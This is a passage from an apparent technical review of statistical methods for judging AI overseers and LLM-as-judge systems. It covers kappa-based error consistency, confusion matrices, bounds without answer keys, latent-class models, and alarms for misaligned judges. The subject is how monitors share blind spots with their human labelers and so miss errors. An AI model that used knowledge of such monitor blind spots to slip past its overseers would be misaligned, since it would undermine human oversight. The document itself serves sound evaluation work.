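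A bootstrap should resample related items as a group, because they are not independent evidence. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people and a language model marked which of 17 kinds of error had occurred in AI agents' attempts at reasoning problems. Each problem involved several decisions, so the bootstrap resampled whole problems. The average kappa between the model and each person was 0.538, with an interval from 0.470 to 0.602. A test with several answers to each prompt should also resample whole prompts. A comparison of two overseers should score both on the same resamples and report the interval for the difference, because two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is real.

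Klein and colleagues also describe a significance test that simulates many pairs of independent judges with about the observed accuracies and counts how often their kappa is at least as far from zero as the real pair's. In the running example, chance alone would typically change the number of joint errors by only four or five, so an excess of 60 shows that the errors are related. However, shared difficulty alone can produce a significant result.

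### Several labelers per item

So far, we have treated the labelers as one judge who gives one verdict per answer. Real datasets often have three or more verdicts per answer, and the result depends heavily on whether we compare the overseer with a single labeler or with the majority.

Three hypothetical labelers share a blind spot that covers 10% of the items. Each also makes random slips on one in nine of the remaining items, so each has an error rate of 20%. The overseer has the same blind spot and makes no other mistakes. Its kappa with any one labeler is 0.62. Its kappa with the majority is 0.85, because the vote removes most of the slips. The kappa between two labelers is only 0.44, because each makes slips that the other does not.

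The overseer's errors are best compared with those in the majority labels if developers use majority labels to train or check it, and with individual labelers' errors if each item gets a single label from whoever is available. Reporting both comparisons is better still, because a higher kappa with the majority than with individuals suggests that the overlap lies in errors the labelers share.

There are two ways to calculate kappa between an overseer and individual people. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues calculated it with each person separately and averaged the results. Athreya and Malladi (*More Accurate, Less Human*, 2026) calculated it once, using the share of people who were right on each item. They tried both methods on 45 models, and the results never differed by more than 0.013.

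Whichever labels one uses, the majority label should not also serve as the correct answer. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, had three native speakers judge whether YouTube comments in their own Arabic dialect were sexist, and treated the majority label as correct. Models made more errors on comments that split the annotators. But when the vote is two to one, this scoring also counts one annotator as wrong, so some of the apparent overlap between human and model errors comes from the scoring. A model that gives the minority label may simply have interpreted the comment as that annotator did.

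An overseer's kappa with its labelers should be judged against the labelers' kappa with one another. A kappa of 0.41 is low if the labelers reach 0.8 with one another, and high if they reach 0.3. This baseline should come from the same items and answer key. The overseer can exceed it. In the imaginary case, the overseer's kappa with each labeler was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between labelers, because the overseer shared their blind spot but not their individual slips.

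Random variation in an overseer's verdicts tends to lower its kappa with every other rater, so a few repeated runs help show whether a low kappa reflects different blind spots or just noise. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six models three times each on the same 300 images, and kappa between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96.

### What the image studies found

The original 2020 study compared ten people with 16 standard image-recognition networks, plus CORnet-S, a network modeled on the brain. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and picked one of 16 categories. The images were 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 "cue conflict" images, which combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

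On the cue conflict images, kappa averaged 0.331 between people. It was only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, and 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, but it was 0.711 between the two networks. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann concluded that people and networks probably use very different strategies, while the networks' strategies are fairly similar.

The accuracy gap weakens this evidence. Counting shape as the correct answer, people were right on about 78% of the cue conflict images and ResNet-50 on 18%. With that gap, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.12, so 0.068 is more than half the maximum. Pairs of people and pairs of networks had much more similar accuracies, so their maximum kappa was much higher. The silhouettes allow a fairer comparison because average accuracies were closer, at 75% for people and 54% for networks. On those images, the more accurate networks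 did make more human-like errors.

In 2021, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues extended the work to 90 people, 52 models and 17 sets of distorted images, with 85,120 human responses. People still agreed more with one another than with the models, but models trained on far more data often came closer to people. Klein and colleagues later reanalyzed this larger dataset, which had been published without confidence intervals. They resampled the images and repeated the entire calculation for each resample, including the averaging over people and conditions.

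The gap between people and models remained clear, but many of the differences between models did not. Every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbors in the ranking. The overall order was still fairly stable, with about 94% of model pairs keeping their order in an average resample. Klein and colleagues also examined Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models partly by their error consistency with people. One model was clearly first, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second. They had to estimate the intervals for Brain-Score indirectly because the benchmark had not kept the models' answers to individual images, which is a good reason to store item-level results.

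Later models are much more accurate, but for a while this did not make their errors more like people's. In *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), the best models matched or beat the best of 19 people on heavily distorted images, but kappa between models and people still ranged from 0 to 0.4, as in the earlier work.

The newest results are more mixed. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models, including recent ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 80 silhouettes with answers from ten people. People's kappa with one another averaged 0.489. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, 30 had a lower kappa with people, typically about three-quarters of that average. The other four had kappas of 0.54 to 0.59, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The most typical person had a kappa of 0.616 with the rest of the group, so these four models agreed with the group about as much as its most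 typical members did.

Eighty images are far too few to rank the four models, and recognizing silhouettes is very different from judging answers. But the researchers did not train the models on these people's responses, so a model can reach a kappa above 0.5 with people it did not learn from.

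## Comparing which wrong answers are given

Error consistency counts two judges as failing together whenever both are wrong on an item, even if one mistook a factual error for bad reasoning and the other noticed no flaw. When a task allows several wrong answers, comparing the ones the judges gave is useful because judges who share a misconception should tend to give the same wrong answer, while judges who only found the item hard will often give different ones.

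### Building the two matrices

A confusion matrix has a row for each correct verdict and a column for each verdict a judge can give. Each cell counts the items with that combination. Suppose labelers and an overseer each sort 300 model-written answers into three groups: sound, factually wrong and badly reasoned. Comparing each set of verdicts with the same answer key gives one matrix for the labelers and one for the overseer. The table below combines them, with the labelers' count first and the overseer's second.

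| Correct answer | Judged sound | Judged factually wrong | Judged badly reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90 / 94 | 6 / 2 | 4 / 4 |
| Factually wrong | 30 / 15 | 58 / 79 | 12 / 6 |
| Badly reasoned | 20 / 24 | 8 / 9 | 72 / 67 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the correct verdicts. The other six cells hold the errors, 80 by the labelers and 60 by the overseer. Each row has 100 items, so the counts are also percentages. If the rows differ in size, one has to convert each row to percentages before comparing them.

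Refusals and missing verdicts need their own column in the matrix. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) added one for the 1.2% of trials in which people failed to respond in time. A task with many labels also needs some of them merged, because most cells would otherwise be empty. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) reduced 1,000 image categories, which would have made a matrix of a million cells, to 16 broad ones.

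### Differences, correlations and distances

The simplest comparison is to subtract one matrix from the other. In the example, the labelers pass 30% of factually wrong answers as sound and the overseer passes 15%, so that cell of the difference matrix is +15 points. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues test every cell for significance and apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With nine cells, the usual 5% threshold becomes about 0.6%. A standard test of 30% against 15% gives a p-value of about 1%, which is above the corrected threshold, so even the largest error difference in this table could be chance. If the judges saw the same items, a paired test is suitable, which looks only at items where exactly one judge made the mistake.

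A less accurate judge will have larger numbers in most of the error cells, whatever kind of mistakes it makes. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues controlled for this by comparing people and image-recognition networks at different levels of visual noise, chosen so that their overall accuracies were within five percentage points. With little or no noise, most cells did not differ significantly. As the noise grew, the networks increasingly gave one answer to everything. At one noise level, AlexNet called 92% of the images bottles and VGG-16 called 62.5% of them dogs, while people still spread their answers over the 16 categories. These networks are very old, but an overseer that gives a default verdict when it can't tell which answer is right would produce the same pattern, with large numbers concentrated in one column.

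Evaluators can rarely adjust difficulty this neatly, but they can divide the count in each error cell by the judge's total errors to get an error distribution. Passing a factual error as sound makes up 37.5% of the labelers' errors (30 of 80) and 25% of the overseer's (15 of 60).

Another option is to list the error cells in the same order for both judges and correlate the two lists. The Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, is 0.83 in the example, but six cells are too few to rely on it much. Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues used this method in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024), where people and a model chose one of four words for the expression in a photograph of someone's eyes. They left out the cells for words that were not offered, since those zeros would have inflated the correlation.

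People and GPT-4o made fairly similar errors on upright photographs, but the similarity was weak when the photographs were upside down. People who misread "threatening" usually chose "angry" in both orientations, while GPT-4o switched to "scared" on the upside-down photographs, which was the least likely error for people. The correlation between people's and GPT-4o's patterns of correct answers hardly changed when the photographs were upside down, so the difference was visible only in their errors.

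For a single number that covers the whole error distribution, Tuli and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon distance:

JS distance = √( [D(p‖m) + D(q‖m)] / 2 )

D(p‖m) = sum over all error cells of pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

Here *p* is the labelers' error distribution, *q* is the overseer's, and *m* is the cell-by-cell average of the two. A cell where a judge made no errors adds nothing to that judge's sum. With base-2 logarithms, the distance ranges from 0 when the distributions are identical to 1 when no cell contains errors from both judges.

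The distance of 0.19 in the example needs a baseline, because two finite samples of errors always differ somewhat. With 80 and 60 errors spread over six cells like these, two judges with the same tendencies would typically be about 0.15 apart, so the data can't show that the labelers and the overseer differ. More cells or fewer errors would raise this baseline. One can estimate it by simulation, drawing both sets of errors from the pooled distribution many times and recording the distances.

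Tuli and colleagues calculated the distance in two ways. The class-wise version adds up the errors in each row, so it compares only which kinds of item a judge gets wrong. The inter-class version keeps every error cell separate (240 cells for 16 categories) and compares what the judge mistook each kind of item for.

The choice of version changed which model looked more human. On cue conflict images, where an object's shape suggests one class and its texture another, error consistency and the class-wise distance both put the Vision Transformer closer to people than ResNet, an older type of network, but the inter-class distance put ResNet closer. Apparently the transformer tended to fail on the same kinds of object as people but mistook them for different things. Some of the reversal may be sampling noise, since each judge's errors are divided among 240 cells, with few in each. Still, error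 consistency showed no correlation with the inter-class distance across the models tested, so one measure can't replace the other.

In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) calculate a related distance row by row, giving more weight to rows with more errors. They add half a count to every cell to keep sparse rows from producing extreme values. They note that the two judges need not have seen the same items, so this kind of comparison works even when only the finished matrices survive, as with old models and datasets.

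### Identical matrices without a single shared error

That convenience has a drawback. Suppose there are 100 items of type A and 100 of type B. The labelers mislabel 10 of the A items as B and 10 of the B items as A. The overseer makes the same number of each kind of error, but on entirely different items.

| Correct answer | Judged A | Judged B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 / 90 | 10 / 10 |
| B | 10 / 10 | 90 / 90 |

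The two matrices are identical, so every cell of the difference matrix is 0, and so is the Jensen-Shannon distance. But the judges are never wrong on the same item. Both are right on 160 of the 200 items, which gives an observed overlap of 0.80, while independent judges with 90% accuracy would have an expected overlap of 0.82. Error consistency is therefore (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11.

If the overseer had made its 20 errors on the same 20 items as the labelers, the matrices would be the same, but error consistency would be 1. Matrices can show that two judges have similar tendencies, but checking whether they err on the same items requires item-level results.

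*CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Ho-Phuoc, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which people and networks chose between two possible objects for each of 2,400 images. The networks' performance predicted human performance well for each type of object, but not for individual images.

### Misclassification agreement

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues propose a measure that keeps both the item and the wrong answer. Misclassification agreement looks only at joint errors, the items that both judges got wrong, and asks how often the two gave the same wrong answer. It corrects for chance in the same way as error consistency:

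misclassification agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose the judges gave the same wrong answer on 60 of 100 joint errors. The expected rate is found by multiplying the two judges' shares for each label and adding the results. If both judges' wrong answers were spread over the same four labels in the proportions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the expected rate would be 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. The score would then be (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.43. With only 100 joint errors, this score is fairly uncertain, with a plausible range of about 0.3 to 0.55.

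This correction prevents two judges from earning a high score just because both say "bottle" whenever they are unsure. But it makes scores too high when there are few labels, because it ignores that a judge who is wrong cannot have given the correct label. With three equally common labels, two judges who choose at random between the two wrong ones will agree half the time. The formula puts their expected agreement at only a third, so they score 0.25 instead of 0. With 16 labels, the score is inflated by less than 0.01. Calculating the expected rate separately for each correct answer, then averaging these rates in proportion to the number of joint errors, fixes the problem.

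Multiple-choice questions need a different baseline, because option B on one question is unrelated to option B on the next. The usual chance rate is 1 divided by the number of wrong options. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one set of questions (33% by chance) and 42% of the time on another (13% by chance). Correcting for chance gives scores of 0.40 and 0.34, which removes most of the 18-point gap between the two sets. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often.

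Newer models show the pattern too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Comparing models' wrong answers with people's is closer to comparing an overseer with its labelers. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 four-option questions, along with the share of students who had chosen each option. When a model answered by letter and was wrong, it chose the students' most popular wrong option 49–59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the wrong options. The smallest Qwen model made 1,781 errors and the largest made 435, but the share of errors that matched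 the students' most popular wrong option rose slightly, from 52% to 59%.

The figure depends on how the model answers. When the researchers scored the text of each option separately, the largest Qwen model's share fell from 59% to 43%. Random choice is also a weak baseline, since good test writers base wrong options on common misconceptions. Another student is a better baseline. In an illustrative question from the paper, 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options, so a student who errs picks the most popular one 46% of the time.

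Misclassification agreement can be low when error consistency is high, and vice versa. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared 31 image models with people on 14 kinds of distorted image. When the contrast was very low, people largely agreed on which images were unrecognizable but not on what they guessed, so error consistency was high and misclassification agreement was low. One kind of warping produced low error consistency and high misclassification agreement, apparently because it made an object look like one particular other object.

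The researchers divided each model's scores by the scores people got when compared with one another, and left out images so distorted that people were guessing. No model came close to the human level. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet, were more human-like than vision transformers under mild distortion and less so under severe distortion. Overlap measured on easy items may therefore be a poor guide to overlap on hard ones, which usually matter more for an overseer.

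### When only one wrong answer exists

Many overseers give only one of two verdicts, such as "correct" or "incorrect", or "A is better" or "B is better". When two judges are both wrong about an item, they always give the same wrong answer, so misclassification agreement is uninformative. Researchers can still compare the direction of the errors and the kinds of items on which they occur.

When the verdicts are "correct" and "incorrect", a judge can make two kinds of error. A false accept approves an incorrect answer, and a false reject turns down a correct one. In the running example of 1,000 answers, suppose that 500 are correct and that each judge's errors are split evenly between the two kinds. The labelers' false-accept and false-reject rates are then both 20%, and the overseer's are both 15%. These overall rates don't suggest a blind spot, but splitting the answers by whether they cite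 a source does.

| Kind of answer | Number | Labelers wrong | Overseer wrong | Joint errors if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect, cites a source | 100 | 60% | 45% | 27 |
| Incorrect, no source | 400 | 10% | 7.5% | 3 |
| Correct, cites a source | 100 | 4% | 3% | 0 |
| Correct, no source | 400 | 24% | 18% | 17 |

Both judges are far too ready to accept an answer with a citation and too ready to reject one without. Similar error rates in a slice, like matching matrices, don't prove that the errors fall on the same items. The last column therefore shows how many joint errors each slice would produce if the judges' errors within it were independent. These total 47, compared with the 30 predicted by independence across the whole set and the 90 observed. The shared bias toward citations thus accounts for about 17 of the 60 excess joint errors, and the other 43 must come from something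 this split doesn't capture.

With preference pairs, the evaluator also has to relabel the verdicts by a property of the answers, such as length, because "A" and "B" are only positions on a screen. One can then compare how often each judge wrongly prefers the longer answer with how often it wrongly prefers the shorter one. It is best to choose the slices before looking at the results, or to find them in one half of the data and check them in the other, because someone who tries fifty slices will find a few that look like shared blind spots by chance. The slices also need to be large enough, since an error rate measured on 100 items is uncertain by up to 10 percentage points either way.

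General leniency can also look like a shared blind spot, because two judges that approve nearly everything will accept many of the same wrong answers. Gorbett and colleagues met this problem when they had models judge whether claims were true, because the models' written verdicts leaned towards "yes". They moved the threshold for a "yes" until the written verdicts accepted as many claims as verdicts read from the models' internal activations. After this adjustment, pairs of models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time in their written verdicts and 9.1% of the time in the verdicts read from activations.

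They also give a formula that separates the effect of the error rates from that of the overlap. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two judges' false-accept rates and *r* is the correlation between their errors:

joint false accepts = p₁p₂ + r × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

The correlation between errors was about the same for written verdicts (0.25) and verdicts read from activations (0.28), so the activation readings had fewer joint errors only because they were more accurate. For incorrect answers that cite a source, the formula gives a joint error rate of 27% with no correlation and 34% with a correlation of 0.3. Most joint errors on these answers would therefore occur because both judges are often wrong about them, and making their errors more independent would help only a little.

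### Graded scales

On a scale from 1 to 5, a rating can be slightly or badly wrong, and a judge can be too generous at every level or only at some. Separating the constant error from the level-specific errors helps before comparing two judges. For each level of the answer key, we average the judge's ratings and subtract the key's rating. The average of these differences across levels is the judge's constant offset, and subtracting it from each difference leaves the error specific to that level. The table shows an invented example with the same number of answers at each level.

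| Level in the answer key | Labelers' average rating | Overseer's average rating | Labelers' error without offset | Overseer's error without offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 3.8 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 4.4 | −0.7 | −0.6 |

The labelers and the overseer both overrate level 2 answers by 0.7 points after their overall offsets (+0.4 for the labelers, 0 for the overseer) are subtracted. If level 2 is for well-written answers with a serious mistake, this is a likely blind spot. It is not visible in their overall averages, which suggest that the overseer corrected the labelers' generosity. The shortfall at level 5 is weaker evidence because ratings can't go above 5, so any random error there lowers the average.

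An offset does little harm when the overseer only ranks answers, but it matters when developers use a fixed cutoff, such as releasing every answer rated 4 or higher. Errors at particular levels can also change the ranking. In the table, the overseer rates answers at levels 2 and 3 only 0.2 points apart on average, so it will often rank them in the wrong order.

Like matrices, these averages don't show whether the two judges err on the same items. Correlating the judges' residuals (each rating minus the key) can show this. A constant offset doesn't affect the correlation, but errors at particular levels do, so it helps to subtract each judge's average error at the item's level first. The remaining correlation shows whether the judges overrate the same individual answers.

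Kim and colleagues correlated the residuals of 20 models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. The residuals were measured against a single set of human ratings, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge are subjective, and this probably raised the figure. If the human rating of a résumé is a point too low, every model's residual on that résumé is a point too high, so the models appear to share an error that came from the human rating. Averaging several independent expert ratings for each item reduces this effect.

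## What can be estimated when the correct answers are unknown

Every measure so far needs an answer key. Without one, an evaluator has only the agreement table, which in the running example shows 830 answers with the same verdict and 170 with different ones. Exactly one of the two judges is wrong on each disagreement, but both could be wrong on none of the 830 agreements or on all of them, so the share of answers that both get wrong could be anywhere from 0% to 83%.

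### Bounds from one extra number

Suppose an audit of the same labelers on an earlier batch put their error rate at 20%. If *j* is the share of answers that both judges get wrong, two lines give its range:

labelers wrong alone = 20% − j, which is at most the 17% of disagreements, so j ≥ 3%

joint errors are also labeler errors, so j ≤ 20%

Only the overseer is wrong on the remaining disagreements, which are j − 3% of the answers. Its total error rate is therefore 2j − 3%, which could be anywhere from 3% to 37%, so it could be far more or far less accurate than its labelers. In the example, the true value of j is 9%, which gives the 15% error rate given earlier.

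A perfect overseer would disagree with these labelers on 20% of the answers, because they get 20% wrong. An imperfect overseer whose errors were independent of theirs would disagree even more often, because most of its errors would fall on answers the labelers got right. This overseer disagrees on only 17%, so it must share the labelers' errors on at least 3% of the answers, and its errors can't be independent of theirs. This reasoning assumes that the labelers are right more than half the time on both correct and incorrect answers, and that their audited error rate still applies.

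*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives the tightest possible bounds of this kind for medical tests, treating sick and healthy patients separately. In one example, the reference test is right 90% of the time for both groups and the new test agrees with it on 90% of patients, so the new test's accuracy could be anything from 80% to 100%. The paper also reanalyzes a rapid COVID-19 test that missed 15.4% of the infections found by a laboratory test. If the laboratory test itself missed 10% of infections and never gave a false positive, the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9%.

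An extra assumption can narrow such bounds. Obradović defines a "tendency to wrongly agree" as the new test being wrong at least half the time when the reference is wrong. In the 90% example, assuming this tendency lowers the upper limit from 100% to 90%. The assumption is false in the running example, although it seems safe for an overseer trained on its labelers' verdicts. The overseer there is wrong on only 45% of the labelers' errors. Assuming at least half would put joint errors between 10% and 20%, which excludes the true 9%.

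The audited error rate is uncertain too. If the 20% came from 200 answers, the labelers' real error rate could plausibly be from 15% to 26%. Allowing for that widens the range for joint errors to 0–26%, which is no longer evidence that the overseer shares the labelers' errors.

### Correcting for known labeler error

Assuming independence replaces the range with a single figure. If *h* is the labelers' error rate and *D* the disagreement rate, and the labelers err equally often on correct and incorrect answers, then:

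overseer's error rate = (D − h) / (1 − 2h)

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives a more general version, which allows different error rates for correct and incorrect answers. In the running example, the formula gives (17% − 20%) / 60%, or −5%. This is impossible, so the evaluator at least knows that an assumption has failed. If the disagreement rate were 23%, the formula would give a believable error rate of 5%. But the overseer would also disagree with the labelers on 23% of answers if it were wrong on 15% and shared twice as many errors with them as chance predicts.

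A related correction starts from the overseer's approval rate and estimates the accuracy of the model it is judging. An overseer that approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones will approve 60% of the answers from a model that is right half the time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works backwards from the 60% to the 50%, using an adjustment from 1978:

true accuracy = (approval rate − rate of false approvals) / (rate of correct approvals − rate of false approvals)

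The method takes the two rates on the right from human labels, which it treats as correct. If any of those labels are wrong, the result estimates how many answers the labelers would approve rather than how many are correct.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the rates may also change from one model to another, which makes comparisons between models fragile. For example, Kim and colleagues found that LLM judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and model against known answers.

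### Inferring the answers from the votes

With more judges, an evaluator can try to infer the correct answers and the error rates together. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the standard method for medical records, where the patient's true condition may be unknown. It works in four steps:

1. Guess the correct answers, for example by majority vote.
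2. Treat the guesses as a key and calculate each judge's confusion matrix, along with how common each answer is.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for every item, so that more reliable judges count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

The method requires at least three judges whose errors are independent given the correct answer. Two judges who each accept or reject an answer can produce four combinations of votes. The frequencies of these combinations add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent numbers. That is too few to determine the five unknowns, which are each judge's false-accept and false-reject rates and the share of answers that are correct.

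| Judges | Numbers in the data | Unknowns if errors are independent | Unknowns if any dependence is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 31 |

Three judges are just enough, provided that each is better than chance. The reason is easiest to see when half the answers are correct and each judge errs equally often on both kinds. For any two independent judges with error rates e₁ and e₂:

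2 × agreement rate − 1 = (1 − 2e₁) × (1 − 2e₂)

Two judges give one equation with two unknowns. Three judges form three pairs, which give three equations with three unknowns.

An overseer trained on the other judges' labels breaks the independence assumption, because it learns whatever errors recur in those labels. In the hypothetical example from the discussion of majority votes, the overseer shared the labelers' blind spot but not their random slips. Two of those labelers agree with each other on 82% of items, and each agrees with the overseer on 90%. Solving the three equations for these three judges gives an error rate of about 10% for each labeler and 0.2% for the overseer, when the real rates are 20% and 10%.

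The inferred answers include the blind spot's errors as if they were correct, so the overseer looks almost perfect because it reproduces those errors without the labelers' other slips. The fit shows no sign of the problem, because a model with seven unknowns can match the seven observed numbers exactly.

Two judges' error rates can be estimated without correct answers if both judge the same two groups of items, which supply six numbers for six unknowns. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of tests for an infection in sheep and goats, lists three conditions: the share of true cases must differ between the groups, each test's error rates must be the same in both, and the tests must be independent given the true condition. An evaluator could use answers from a weak model and a strong model as the two groups. But the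 strong model's mistakes are probably harder to spot, which would make the judges' error rates differ between the groups, and an overseer trained on the labelers' verdicts would still not be independent of them.

### Modeling the dependence

One way to include the dependence in the model is to add the difficulty of each item, as in GLAD, a well-known version that Chew and colleagues describe. This accounts for some shared difficulty, but it can't represent a blind spot, where judges are wrong more often than not, because a hard item in such a model moves a competent judge's accuracy toward chance but never below it.

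More general models allow particular judges to err together. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that the analyst then has to know which ones do, ideally from how the tests work. Here the evaluator knows that the overseer learned from the labelers. But with three judges, adding even one term for that link on correct answers and another on incorrect answers would leave nine unknowns to estimate from seven numbers. The evaluator therefore needs more judges, other than extra runs of the same overseer, and preferably ones that did not learn from the same labels.

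The data also may not show which form of dependence is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for evaluating tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms are usually very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests, even though they give substantially different accuracy estimates.

In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) apply these ideas to panels of LLM judges by modeling how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together. They prove that a vote that assumes independent judges can keep getting a fixed share of items wrong however many judges are added, even if every judge is better than chance. In their example, the judges sometimes all vote wrong together on one class of items. The best rule still recognizes that class because the judges agree so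 strongly only on those items. It would lose that clue if they agreed just as strongly on both classes.

With six LLM judges, the model beat a weighted vote by 90% to 82% on passage relevance, 79% to 72% on toxic comments and 68% to 61% on summaries. In the toxicity test, the "correct" label was whatever at least half of the human annotators chose, so the gain doesn't show whether the model corrects mistakes that the annotators shared with the judges.

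*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains judges' scores by hidden factors, one of which is quality, while the others are shared biases such as a preference for long answers. Across 12 benchmarks, the method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges. One version needs three groups of judges that are independent of each other once the hidden factors are known. Another has to identify which factor is quality, and by default it picks the one that most strongly affects scores across judges. If every judge learned from the same labelers, that factor could be a bias or a mix of quality and bias. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items when the default may fail, but ratings from the same labelers could reintroduce the bias.

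### Repeated inspection under a shared bias

JABER, the quality-control framework by Yang and colleagues, models reviewers inspecting a single label one after another. It tracks the joint probability of whether the label is correct and whether a shared bias is affecting the reviews. The log-odds that a reviewer approves the label are +*w* if it is correct and −*w* if it is wrong. An active bias in the label's favor adds *d* to the log-odds.

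If *d* is greater than *w*, reviewers approve a wrong label more often than not, and a checker that ignores the bias becomes certain that the label is correct. At *d* = 2*w*, reviewers approve a wrong label under the bias exactly as often as a correct label without it, so no number of inspections can distinguish the two explanations. If the label starts with an 80% chance of being correct and the bias has a 30% chance of being active, JABER's confidence in the wrong label would settle at about 90%, while the confidence of the checker that ignores the bias would approach 100%. A fresh label can help distinguish the two explanations, but only if the bias affects labeling and inspection differently.

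This tie nearly occurs in real data. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, a test of LLM judges, Yang and colleagues found that follow-up judgments supported correct initial choices 68.8% of the time and incorrect ones 68.5%. Each supporting judgment therefore multiplies the odds that the initial choice is correct by only about 1.004. On another dataset, support was 17 percentage points higher for correct labels, so more judgments can help.

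The measured gains from JABER are modest. In simulations where it was given the strength of the bias, it reduced the combined cost of checks and errors by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. When errors carried a high penalty, planning several steps ahead reduced the cost by 10.05% compared with planning one step. In a test on 40 factual claims, the reviewing models received background information that could be misleading. JABER got every final label right, while the checker that ignored bias made one error. However, a sequence of checks fixed in advance did as well as JABER, and under lower penalties JABER's combined cost was 19% higher than that of the version with separate tracking. JABER also needed 16 claims with known answers for calibration.

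### Checks that need no answer key

Some conclusions hold whatever the correct answers are. At least one judge is wrong on each disagreement, so the two error rates in the running example must add up to at least 17%. The judges therefore cannot both be more than 91.5% accurate.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, turns this reasoning into an alarm. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks every possible set of totals for the correct answers. If no set would allow all the judges to meet that minimum, at least one of them must fall short. In a demonstration with 25 comparisons, GPT-4 and a panel of researchers each chose the first answer, the second or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes from their totals that they could not both be more than 50% accurate on all three types of item, but the totals don't prove this. GPT-4 chose the first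 answer 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times, while the panel's totals were 4, 18 and 3. If the correct totals were 5, 15 and 5, GPT-4 could be right on 5, 10 and 5 of those items and the panel on 4, 15 and 3, which is more than half of each type for both. Even a valid alarm doesn't identify which judge is at fault.

An alarm that checks every case correctly never goes off by mistake, provided that the items have correct answers, but shared errors make it less sensitive. With independent errors, the overseer and labelers in the running example would disagree on 29% of answers, so they could not both be more than 85.5% accurate. The shared errors raise that limit to 91.5%, so an alarm that requires at least 90% accuracy would not go off, even though neither judge is that accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that no check of this kind can detect a mistake that all the judges agree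 on.

### When to report bounds and what to audit

An evaluator should report bounds when the labelers' error rate comes from a separate audit and nobody has checked answers that both the labelers and the overseer judged. The evaluator can also report a single estimate from a statistical model, along with the dependence the model assumes. If two plausible assumptions give very different estimates, the evaluator should report that difference too.

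If the earlier audit's answers are still available, running the overseer on the audited items gives the joint errors directly, as long as those answers were not in the overseer's training data. This takes a few hundred model calls.

Otherwise, experts should check a random sample of the answers on which the overseer and labelers agree. The table shows typical results for the running example, with approximate 95% ranges.

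| Agreed answers checked | Errors found | Joint errors as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3–20% |
| 100 | 11 | 5–15% |
| 200 | 22 | 6–13% |
| 400 | 43 | 7–12% |

With 200 checks, the range for the overseer's own error rate narrows from 3–37% to about 9–24%, if the labelers' error rate really is 20%. Also checking a random sample of the disagreements removes the need to rely on that old 20% figure.

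The sample has to be random. If reviewers chose the 200 answers themselves, finding 22 errors would establish only that joint errors make up between 2% and 65% of all answers, because the 630 unchecked agreements could all be right or all be wrong.

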